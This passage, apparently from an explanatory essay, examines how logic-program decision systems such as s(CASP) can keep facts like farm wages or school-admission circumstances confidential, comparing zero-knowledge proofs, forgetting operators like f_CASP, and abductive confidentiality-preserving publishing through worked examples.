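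A cooperative could use such a system to decide who gets energy without the treasurer seeing a payroll. But Bea would receive only the answer. Jääger and Pankova designed the language to answer queries, and the servers can't determine which rule failed, so they can't print it. The cooperative could write extra rules that return a ground such as "low pay" as part of the answer, but nobody could inspect the steps behind it. Each farm would also have to upload its own wage, and a treasurer who can't read the figure won't notice if it is false.

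### Proving that a hidden derivation exists

A zero-knowledge proof comes closer to a justification. *zk-Agreements* (2025) describes it as a way for one party, the prover, to convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The usual notation has a public part x and a secret part w, called the witness:

```
The prover knows a w for which C(x, w) = 1.
```

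The prover claims to know a secret w that passes the test C for the public facts x. If the system is sound, a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of passing with a false statement. Zero knowledge means that a program without the secret could produce messages that look just like the real ones, so the messages can't reveal the secret. In *zk-Agreements*, x is the visible outcome of a contract, and w contains its confidential terms and the record of how the parties carried them out. The verifier learns that the outcome complies with the terms without reading them.

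The witness can also be a chain of logical reasoning. *Coinductive Proofs of Regular Expression Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2025) presents Crêpe, a system for showing that two text-search patterns match exactly the same texts. The prover keeps the logical deduction secret, and the verifier learns only that a valid one exists. The prover first commits to the deduction, which is like putting it in a sealed envelope. The verifier can't see inside, but can check that all the calculations on the contents are consistent with each other.

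These systems deal with contracts and search patterns, so the following is only a sketch of how a logic program might use the same idea:

1. An auditor compares the cooperative's program with the bylaw, and the cooperative publishes a commitment to that program.
2. Each month it publishes a commitment to the complete records.
3. s(CASP) derives `not gets_energy(bea)`, and the office keeps the derivation secret.
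4. The office sends Bea a zero-knowledge proof that a valid derivation exists from the committed program and records.
5. A program on her phone checks the proof.

The last step need not take long. A UN handbook on privacy-preserving computation (2023) describes a type of proof, called a SNARK, that has a constant size and takes roughly constant effort to check. Producing one takes more work, because the office would have to translate the whole test into arithmetic, including the dual rules and the universal quantifier on which Bea's refusal depends.

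The proof would cover some of the five checks on a justification but not others:

| Check | What the zero-knowledge proof contributes |
|---|---|
| Each step follows from the rules | Establishes this without showing the steps |
| The rules match the bylaw | Nothing, so the auditor has to check before the cooperative commits |
| The facts match the records | Nothing, unless the office also opens the committed entries for Bea's farm |
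| Nothing relevant is missing | Nothing, because a gap in the committed records remains a gap |
| The published program is the one that ran | Shows that the decision follows from the committed program, whatever ran in the office |

Bea would know that nobody invented a special rule for her, but not whether her wage or her fees were the problem, so she would still need the two-sentence letter. The combination makes more sense for a lender with secret rules, whose customers would otherwise have no way to check that the stated reasons came from the real program. People could still draw conclusions from the decision itself.

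Multiple answer sets create another difficulty. In a program like Peter's, where the rules allow either a lens or surgery, the clinic could give a valid proof that a derivation of the lens exists without revealing the equally good derivation of surgery. It would also have to prove that no answer set contains surgery, which it couldn't do once Peter's record shows that his parents are rich. Zero-knowledge researchers are actively studying proofs that something is impossible. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) concerns such proofs for ordinary logical formulas, where the prover has to show that no assignment of true and false satisfies all of them.

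## Removing confidential facts from the program by forgetting

Redaction can remove Ana's wage from the neighbours' version of a justification, but an auditor who compares the cooperative's rules with the bylaw has to read the program, where the line `wage(ana, 1800).` is still visible. Fidilio-Allende and Arias raise this problem and propose giving the auditor a different program. In a process called forgetting, a computer rewrites the original to remove the confidential predicates without changing the answers about everything else.

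### What forgetting removes

Forgetting can tidy up a program by removing helper predicates that nobody needs any more. Gonçalves, Knorr and Leite (2021), in *Forgetting in Answer Set Programming*, also mention legal uses, such as carrying out a court order to delete illegally acquired information or a person's request for erasure under the GDPR. They define a forgetting operator f as a function that takes a program P and a set V of statements. It returns a program, written f(P, V), that doesn't mention V but preserves the relations between all the other statements. One of their examples is:

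```
a :- not b.
b :- not c.
e :- d.
d :- a.
```

Suppose a program has four rules: `a` holds if `b` cannot be derived, `b` holds if `c` cannot be derived, `e` holds if `d` does, and `d` holds if `a` does. To forget `d`, the operator replaces the last two rules with `e :- a.` If it only deleted them, `e` would no longer depend on `a`. To forget `c` instead, the operator turns the second rule into the fact `b.`, because no rule in the program derives `c`.

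The basic method is substitution, which Berthold, Gonçalves and colleagues (2019), in *A Syntactic Operator for Forgetting that Satisfies Strong Persistence*, illustrate with a program of four rules. In a version for the cooperative, a farm is suspended if it owes fees or if it is under investigation:

```
gets_warning(ana) :- suspended(ana).
gets_energy(ana)  :- not suspended(ana).
suspended(ana)    :- unpaid_fees(ana).
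suspended(ana)    :- investigated(ana).
```

If the cooperative forgets `suspended(ana)`, each rule that needed it gets the conditions that could have established it, and the rule that needed its absence gets the absence of all of them:

```
gets_warning(ana) :- unpaid_fees(ana).
gets_warning(ana) :- investigated(ana).
gets_energy(ana)  :- not unpaid_fees(ana), not investigated(ana).
```

The explanation is now "Ana's farm gets a warning if it has unpaid fees or is under investigation. It gets energy if there is no evidence of either." It no longer contains the word "suspended", but the investigation is now a direct reason for the warning. An organisation that wants to hide the investigation has to forget `investigated(ana)` itself.

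Substitution also keeps the result readable for auditors. Some older methods first work out which interpretations the new program should have and then construct rules to match. Berthold and colleagues give a three-rule program for which such a method produces 20 rules when two would be enough.

All these definitions treat each statement as a single symbol without variables. To use them on the cooperative's policy, a programmer first has to write the rules out for each farm.

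### Keeping the answers the same when the program changes

An organisation's program changes all the time. New records arrive every month, and now and then a members' meeting amends the rules. There are three standards for how well the rewritten program has to keep up. In the formulas, AS(P) stands for all the answer sets of P, and ‖V means that the forgotten statements have been struck out of them:

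```
Consequence persistence:  AS(f(P, V)) = AS(P)‖V

Uniform persistence:      AS(f(P, V) ∪ R) = AS(P ∪ R)‖V
                          for every set R of facts that doesn't mention V

Strong persistence:       AS(f(P, V) ∪ R) = AS(P ∪ R)‖V
                          for every set R of rules that doesn't mention V
```

Under consequence persistence, the rewritten program has the same answer sets as the original, apart from the forgotten statements. *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation* (2025) stresses that forgetting may neither remove an answer set nor add one. Under uniform persistence, the answer sets must still match after any facts are added to both programs, and under strong persistence, after any rules are added. A fact is a rule without conditions, so strong persistence implies the other two.

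Consequence persistence alone isn't enough for an office that keeps using the program. The four rules about a to e have only one answer set, {b}, and so does the one-line program `b.` But if someone adds the fact c, the four rules give {a, c, d, e} and the one-line program gives {b, c}. Likewise, a rewritten program could give correct results for every farm today and fail as soon as the treasurer enters a new debt.

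Facts and rules can also come apart. Compare these two programs:

```
a or b.              % first program

a :- not b.          % second program
b :- not a.
```

The first program means "a or b holds", and the second means "a holds if b cannot be derived, and b holds if a cannot be derived". Both have the answer sets {a} and {b}, and adding the same facts to each never makes their answer sets differ. Adding the rules `a :- b.` and `b :- a.`, which make a hold exactly when b does, does make them differ. The first program then has the answer set {a, b}, while the second has none, so s(CASP) could no longer answer any query about it.

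None of the three standards covers a change to the forgotten statements. If the cooperative forgets the wages and a clerk then corrects Bea's wage from 1,500 to 1,800, the rewritten program has no place for the correction. The office has to correct the original program and forget the wages again. Forgetting therefore produces a copy for outside readers, and the office still has to keep the full payroll and guard it.

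### When strong persistence is impossible

For some years nobody knew whether an operator could always achieve strong persistence. In 2016 Gonçalves, Knorr and Leite, in *You Can't Always Forget What You Want*, proved that it can't. Their counterexample has four rules:

```
a :- p.
b :- q.
p :- not q.
q :- not p.
```

For example, a school authority may either count a confidential circumstance (p) or ignore it (q). If it counts the circumstance, the child goes to school a, and otherwise to school b. The answer sets are {a, p} and {b, q}.

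Suppose there were a program F that mentions only a and b and behaves like this one whatever rules we add. The proof looks at the set {a, b}:

1. Add the facts a and b to both programs. The original now has answer sets that contain a and b, so F must accept {a, b} as well. This set therefore satisfies all the rules of F.
2. Without any additions, no answer set of the original contains both a and b, so {a, b} must fail as an answer set of F. The only way for it to fail is that a smaller set is enough to satisfy the rules of F that remain after the test for answer sets. That smaller set is the empty set, {a} or {b}.
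3. Suppose it is the empty set. Add `a :- b.` and `b :- a.`, which the empty set also satisfies, so {a, b} still fails in F. But it succeeds in the original, where p gives a, and a gives b.
4. Suppose it is {a}. Add the fact a, which {a} also satisfies, so {a, b} still fails in F. But in the original, q gives b, and the new fact supplies a.
5. Suppose it is {b}. The same argument works with the fact b.

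Each possibility leads to a contradiction, so F can't exist. The theorem doesn't mean that forgetting usually fails. Gonçalves and colleagues also give an exact test for which statements an operator can forget from which programs. Plain substitution is enough for the cooperative's rules, because no statement in them depends on itself. The failures come from loops, which the s(LAW) program for school admissions uses to represent discretion and vague terms.

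An organisation in this position could accept an imperfect result. Berthold, in *On Syntactic Forgetting with relativized Strong Persistence*, discusses a shorter version of the same program and one possible replacement:

```
a or b.
a :- not not a.
b :- not not b.
```

The double negation `not not a` holds if a is in the answer set. It gives no independent support to a, so the second rule leaves a free to hold or not. The three rules together mean "At least one of a and b holds, and each may hold by itself." They preserve both original answer sets but also allow {a, b}, in which the child goes to both schools. If we drop the last two rules, only the two correct answer sets remain. But if we then add the fact a, the shortened program rules out b holding alongside it, which the original would have allowed.

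Another way out is to ask for less. Under relativised strong persistence, which Saribatur and Woltran defined in 2024, the programs need to agree only when the added rules stick to a chosen list of statements. Berthold constructed an operator that achieves this whenever possible. In the school example, a replacement exists if future amendments concern only a:

```
a :- not b.
b :- not a.
b :- not not b.
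```

This program has the answer sets {a} and {b}. If someone adds the fact a, the answer sets become {a} and {a, b}, as in the original. If someone adds the fact b, the program no longer matches the original, because {a, b} is missing. A cooperative might well know which parts of its policy the members could amend next year, so I think this standard deserves more attention from people who want to use forgetting in practice.

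Aguado, Cabalar and colleagues (2024), in *Syntactic ASP forgetting with forks*, present an operator that always works and guarantees strong persistence. But its result may contain a fork, a symbol that ordinary logic programs don't have. A fork combines two programs by pooling their answer sets. In the school example, one side would be the fact a and the other the fact b, and any added rules would apply to both. Aguado and colleagues can turn some forks back into ordinary rules, but the 2016 theorem means this one has to stay, so s(CASP) couldn't run the resulting program as it stands.

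The remaining option, which f_CASP uses, is to allow new auxiliary statements in the rewritten program and ignore them when comparing the answer sets. The theorem doesn't exclude this, since it concerns programs that mention only what is left of the original.

### How f_CASP works

Fidilio-Allende and Arias presented f_CASP in 2024. It relies on the dual rules that s(CASP) already generates to state when a predicate fails. f_CASP goes through the predicates to be forgotten one at a time:

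1. It prepares the program. If the predicate is a fact, has no rules at all or is part of an even loop, f_CASP adds auxiliary predicates called `neg_1`, `neg_2` and so on, with rules for them.
2. It generates the dual rule of the predicate.
3. It replaces the predicate with the conditions of its own rules wherever it occurs, and replaces its negation with the conditions of the dual rule.
4. After the last predicate, it can turn all double negations into even loops. This step is optional. s(CASP) doesn't support `not not` directly, but some other solvers, such as clingo, do.

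One of their examples starts from this program:

```
p :- not not p.
q :- p.
r :- not p.
```

Say that p means "the school counts a confidential circumstance", q "the child gets a place" and r "the child goes on the waiting list". The first rule leaves the school free to count the circumstance or not. The answer sets are {p, q} and {r}. After forgetting p, f_CASP returns:

```
q     :- not neg_1.
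r     :- not not neg_1.
neg_1 :- not not neg_1.
```

Here `neg_1` replaces "not p". The second original rule required p, and its new version requires the absence of `neg_1`. The third required the absence of p, and its new version uses a double negation. The last rule allows `neg_1` to hold or not, as p could before.

We can check the result by guessing the set {q}. It doesn't contain `neg_1`, so the test deletes the last two rules, the first becomes the fact q, and the guess passes. If we guess {r, `neg_1`}, the test deletes the first rule and the other two become the facts r and `neg_1`, so this guess also passes. Removing the auxiliary statement `neg_1` from these answer sets leaves {q} and {r}, the same as the original answer sets with p removed.

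Another example compares f_CASP with f_AC, an operator from 2019:

```
q :- not not q, b.
a :- q.
c :- not q.
```

In school terms, the school may count a criterion (q), but only if the child meets it (b). If the school counts it, the child gets in (a), and otherwise the child goes on the waiting list (c). The program has no fact b, so its only answer set is {c}. When f_AC forgets q, it introduces an auxiliary statement, here called `delta_q`:

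```
a       :- b, delta_q.
c       :- not delta_q.
c       :- not b.
delta_q :- not not delta_q.
```

Nothing ties `delta_q` to b, so it can hold or not even for a child who doesn't meet the criterion. The new program has the answer sets {c} and {c, delta_q}, which are the same decision twice. f_CASP instead returns:

```
a     :- not neg_1, b.
c     :- not not neg_1.
c     :- not b.
neg_1 :- not not neg_1.
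neg_1 :- not b.
```

The last rule forces `neg_1` to hold whenever b is missing, which leaves only {c, neg_1}. A duplicate doesn't change any decision, but an official who received two justifications for the waiting list might think there were two lawful options.

### How well the method is tested

Fidilio-Allende and Arias compare f_CASP with four earlier operators:

| Operator | Uniform persistence | Strong persistence | Loops | Same result in any order | Variables | Constraints |
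|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f_SU | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| f_SP | yes | maybe | no | no | no | no |
| f*_SP | yes | maybe | yes | yes | no | no |
| f_AC | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| f_CASP | yes | yes | yes | yes | maybe | maybe |

The entries in the last row are less well supported than they seem. Berthold and colleagues proved that f_SP achieves strong persistence whenever this is possible, which is why its entry there is "maybe". The "yes" for f_CASP is a belief based on examples from earlier papers. Fidilio-Allende and Arias listed proving its properties as future work, along with support for variables and constraints, and no later version with either seems to have appeared.

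One property that needs a proof is that the order of forgetting doesn't matter. One of their examples has the rules `a :- p, q.`, `q :- not p.` and `p :- not not p.`, and f_CASP gives the same program whether it forgets p or q first. In that program, a requires `neg_1` to be both absent and present, so it never holds, which is right because p and q never hold together. However, Berthold warns that forgetting several statements together isn't, in general, the same as forgetting them one after another. He also says that nobody should do it by hand, and has put implementations of several operators online. The auxiliary statements may protect f_CASP from this problem, but one example with three rules can't show that they always do.

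### School places and surplus energy

Fidilio-Allende and Arias describe two uses of forgetting. In the first, they remove medical and socio-economic information, and information about gender-based violence, from a model of the law on school places in Madrid. They report that this preserves the model's decisions and its explainability. They cite the education law as Organic Law 2/2004 of 3 May, which looks like a mistake because *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* gives it as Organic Law 2/2006 of 3 May.

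The second use is the system for agricultural cooperatives on which the example of Ana and Bea is based. Fidilio-Allende and Arias described it in a separate 2024 paper, *Private-Safe (Logic-Based) Decision Systems for Energy Assignment in Agricultural Cooperatives*. They report that forgetting keeps the wages and productivity confidential without affecting the decisions or the justifications.

They call both use cases "real", but they also list applying f_CASP to real use cases as future work. This probably means that they modelled real situations and that no authority or cooperative has used the results. Their extended abstract doesn't include the programs before and after forgetting, so readers can't compare the justifications. But readers can easily use the cooperative's small program to test the claim that the justifications survive forgetting.

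### What is left of Ana's justification

The first step is to write out the rules for Ana and Bea:

```
gets_energy(ana) :- member(ana), pays_fairly(ana), not suspended(ana).
gets_energy(bea) :- member(bea), pays_fairly(bea), not suspended(bea).
pays_fairly(ana) :- wage(ana, 1800), output(ana, 4000).
```

The suspension rules and the records do not change. The grounder has already evaluated the comparisons, removing Ana's from her rule because it is true and deleting Bea's whole rule about fair pay because her comparison is false. The threshold of 0.4 is therefore gone from the program before the cooperative has forgotten anything, and the auditor can no longer check whether the programmer used the right one.

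Now the cooperative forgets all wages and outputs. By substitution, Ana's rule about fair pay becomes a bare fact:

```
pays_fairly(ana).
```

Her justification now ends at "the farm ana pays fairly", with nothing below it. If the cooperative considers even that too revealing and forgets `pays_fairly` as well, Ana's main rule becomes:

```
gets_energy(ana) :- member(ana), not suspended(ana).
```

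"Ana's farm gets energy if it is a member and nothing shows that it is suspended." Bea's main rule also disappears, because it needed `pays_fairly(bea)`, which nothing can establish.

| Version | Reason why Ana gets energy | Reason why Bea gets none |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | Her wage of 1,800 meets the threshold for her output | 1,500 is less than 0.4 × 4,000 |
| Wages and outputs forgotten | She pays fairly, for no stated reason | No evidence that she pays fairly, for no stated reason |
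| `pays_fairly` also forgotten | She is a member and isn't suspended | There is no rule under which she could get any |

All three versions make the same decisions, even when new facts about fees are added. For example, if the treasurer adds `unpaid_fees(ana).`, all three refuse Ana energy. Fidilio-Allende and Arias are right about this half of the claim, at least for a simple program.

The justifications survive only in that s(CASP) can still print one. In the second version, Bea can't tell low pay from a wage record that a clerk forgot to enter, a difference the original proof would have shown her. The third version is worse because it misdescribes the policy. An auditor who read Ana's rule would conclude that wages don't matter. Since Bea is also a member in good standing but has no rule, it would look as if somebody had left her out, and the auditor might reasonably ask why.

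Redaction leaves the full tree in the office, where an auditor with permission can open it. Forgetting removes steps from the program so that someone who has only the rewritten version can't recover them.

This cooperative could protect the payroll more simply by having the office give the auditor the three general rules without any records. The rules are no secret, since the members adopted the 0.4 threshold themselves. The auditor could compare the rules with the bylaw and try them on invented farms, including one exactly at the threshold, but somebody else would still have to check the real wages.

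Forgetting has more to offer when the confidential matter occurs in the rules themselves, as it does in school admissions. Suppose a program gave priority to large families and to victims of violence:

```
priority(S) :- large_family(S).
priority(S) :- victim(S).
```

If Lucía's family has a record as victims, forgetting `victim` leaves the bare fact `priority(lucia)`, so the auditor can't read the reason. But every other child with priority has a rule that mentions a large family, so Lucía's bare fact stands out, and anyone who knows the regulations can work out what it replaced.

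Forgetting several circumstances together would help, because a bare fact could then stand for any of them. Fidilio-Allende and Arias do this with medical, socio-economic and violence-related information. If the office forgot large families too, Lucía wouldn't stand out at all, but the auditor couldn't check anybody's priority. Forgetting protects children by hiding the differences between their circumstances that the auditor needs to see.

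A version of f_CASP with variables and constraints would raise a further problem. Substituting the records into the general rule about fair pay could produce this:

```
pays_fairly(F) :- F = ana, 1800 #>= 0.4 * 4000.
```

The predicates `wage` and `output` are gone, as the definition of forgetting requires, but both of Ana's figures remain. The operator would have to simplify the comparison before anyone published the program, and that would remove the threshold again.

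### What an auditor could decode

Auxiliary statements can also disclose confidential facts. In the worked example, `neg_1` holds exactly when the forgotten p doesn't, so an auditor who has guessed what `neg_1` stands for and finds it missing from an answer set knows that p held. Guessing isn't very difficult, since the rule `q :- not neg_1.` gives the child a place when `neg_1` is absent. If the regulations name only one circumstance with that effect, the auditor can tell that `neg_1` stands for the absence of that circumstance.

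The counterexample from 2016 makes this even plainer. f_CASP can forget both p and q from it, with this result:

```
a     :- not not neg_2.
b     :- not not neg_1.
neg_1 :- not not neg_1.
neg_2 :- not neg_1.
```

The rewritten program has the answer sets {a, neg_2} and {b, neg_1}, where the original had {a, p} and {b, q}. It is in effect the original program with p renamed to `neg_2` and q renamed to `neg_1`.

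The optional last step goes further in the same direction. To run the worked example in s(CASP), a programmer has to replace the double negation with an even loop, for instance:

```
neg_1 :- not pos_1.
pos_1 :- not neg_1.
```

"`neg_1` holds if there is no way to derive `pos_1`, and the other way round." Now `pos_1` holds exactly when p did, so the program again contains the forgotten statement, under a different name.

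This problem is not specific to f_CASP. The 2016 theorem shows that a and b can keep their relations in such a program only if something else serves the function of p and q, and anything that does so also carries the information in p and q. A fork needs no new names, but it still shows that there are two cases, with a in one and b in the other. New names protect against a casual reader or a search of the file for the word "victim", but they make the justification harder to use, because a parent can do nothing with the line "there is no evidence that neg_1 holds".

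### Publishing a program that keeps a secret

Forgetting guarantees that the remaining answers stay the same, but readers may still be able to infer what was removed. In *Confidentiality-Preserving Data Publishing for Credulous Users by Extended Abduction* (Inoue, Sakama and Wiese, 2011), an organisation instead lists what must stay secret and what readers probably already know. A program then adds or deletes as few facts and rules as possible so that the secrets no longer follow.

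Their example is a medical database:

```
ill(X, aids) or ill(X, flu) :- treat(X, medi1), not treat(X, medi2).
ill(mary, aids).
treat(pete, medi1).
```

A hospital's program might contain one rule and two facts: "Anyone who gets the first medicine, and has no record of the second, has Aids or flu. Mary has Aids. Pete gets the first medicine." The hospital wants to hide who has Aids. Deleting the fact about Mary protects her, but not Pete. He has Aids in one answer set and flu in another, and Inoue and colleagues assume a credulous reader, who believes anything that holds in at least one answer set. To protect Pete, the hospital can delete the record of his medicine, delete the rule, or add a false record that he also gets the second medicine.

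The condition for a safe program is:

```
cred(K_pub ∪ prior, C) = ∅     for every secret C
```

K_pub is the published program and prior is what the reader already knows. The function cred returns every instance of C that holds in at least one answer set of the two combined, so the condition means that a reader who adds their own knowledge to the program still can't infer a secret. For example, a reader may know that people with flu can't work, and the hospital has to take that into account if it also wants to hide who can't work. Inoue and colleagues left more cautious readers, who believe only what holds in every answer set, for later work.

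The cooperative's rewritten program fails this test. Suppose Bea's low pay is the secret, and the cooperative has forgotten the wages, the outputs and `pays_fairly`. Her neighbour Carl knows the bylaw, so his prior knowledge includes:

```
low_pay(F) :- member(F), not gets_energy(F), not unpaid_fees(F).
```

The rule "A member farm that gets no energy and has no unpaid fees pays too little" yields `low_pay(bea)` when combined with the rewritten program. Forgetting can't prevent this, because it has to preserve the decision that reveals the confidential fact.

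The method of Inoue and colleagues could prevent it, but only by changing answers that forgetting would keep. The cooperative could satisfy the condition by deleting the fact that Bea is a member, or by adding a false fact, either that she gets energy or that she owes fees. A hospital that releases data for research might accept a few false entries, but an auditor checking whether the cooperative treated Bea correctly could not. Bea could also rightly object to a program that lists her as a debtor.

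The condition is still useful to an organisation that would never publish a false record. Before giving a rewritten program to an auditor, the organisation can write down what the auditor is likely to know and run the test on the program and that knowledge together. If the decision itself reveals a secret, the organisation needs a different auditor, a different rule or the consent of the person concerned.
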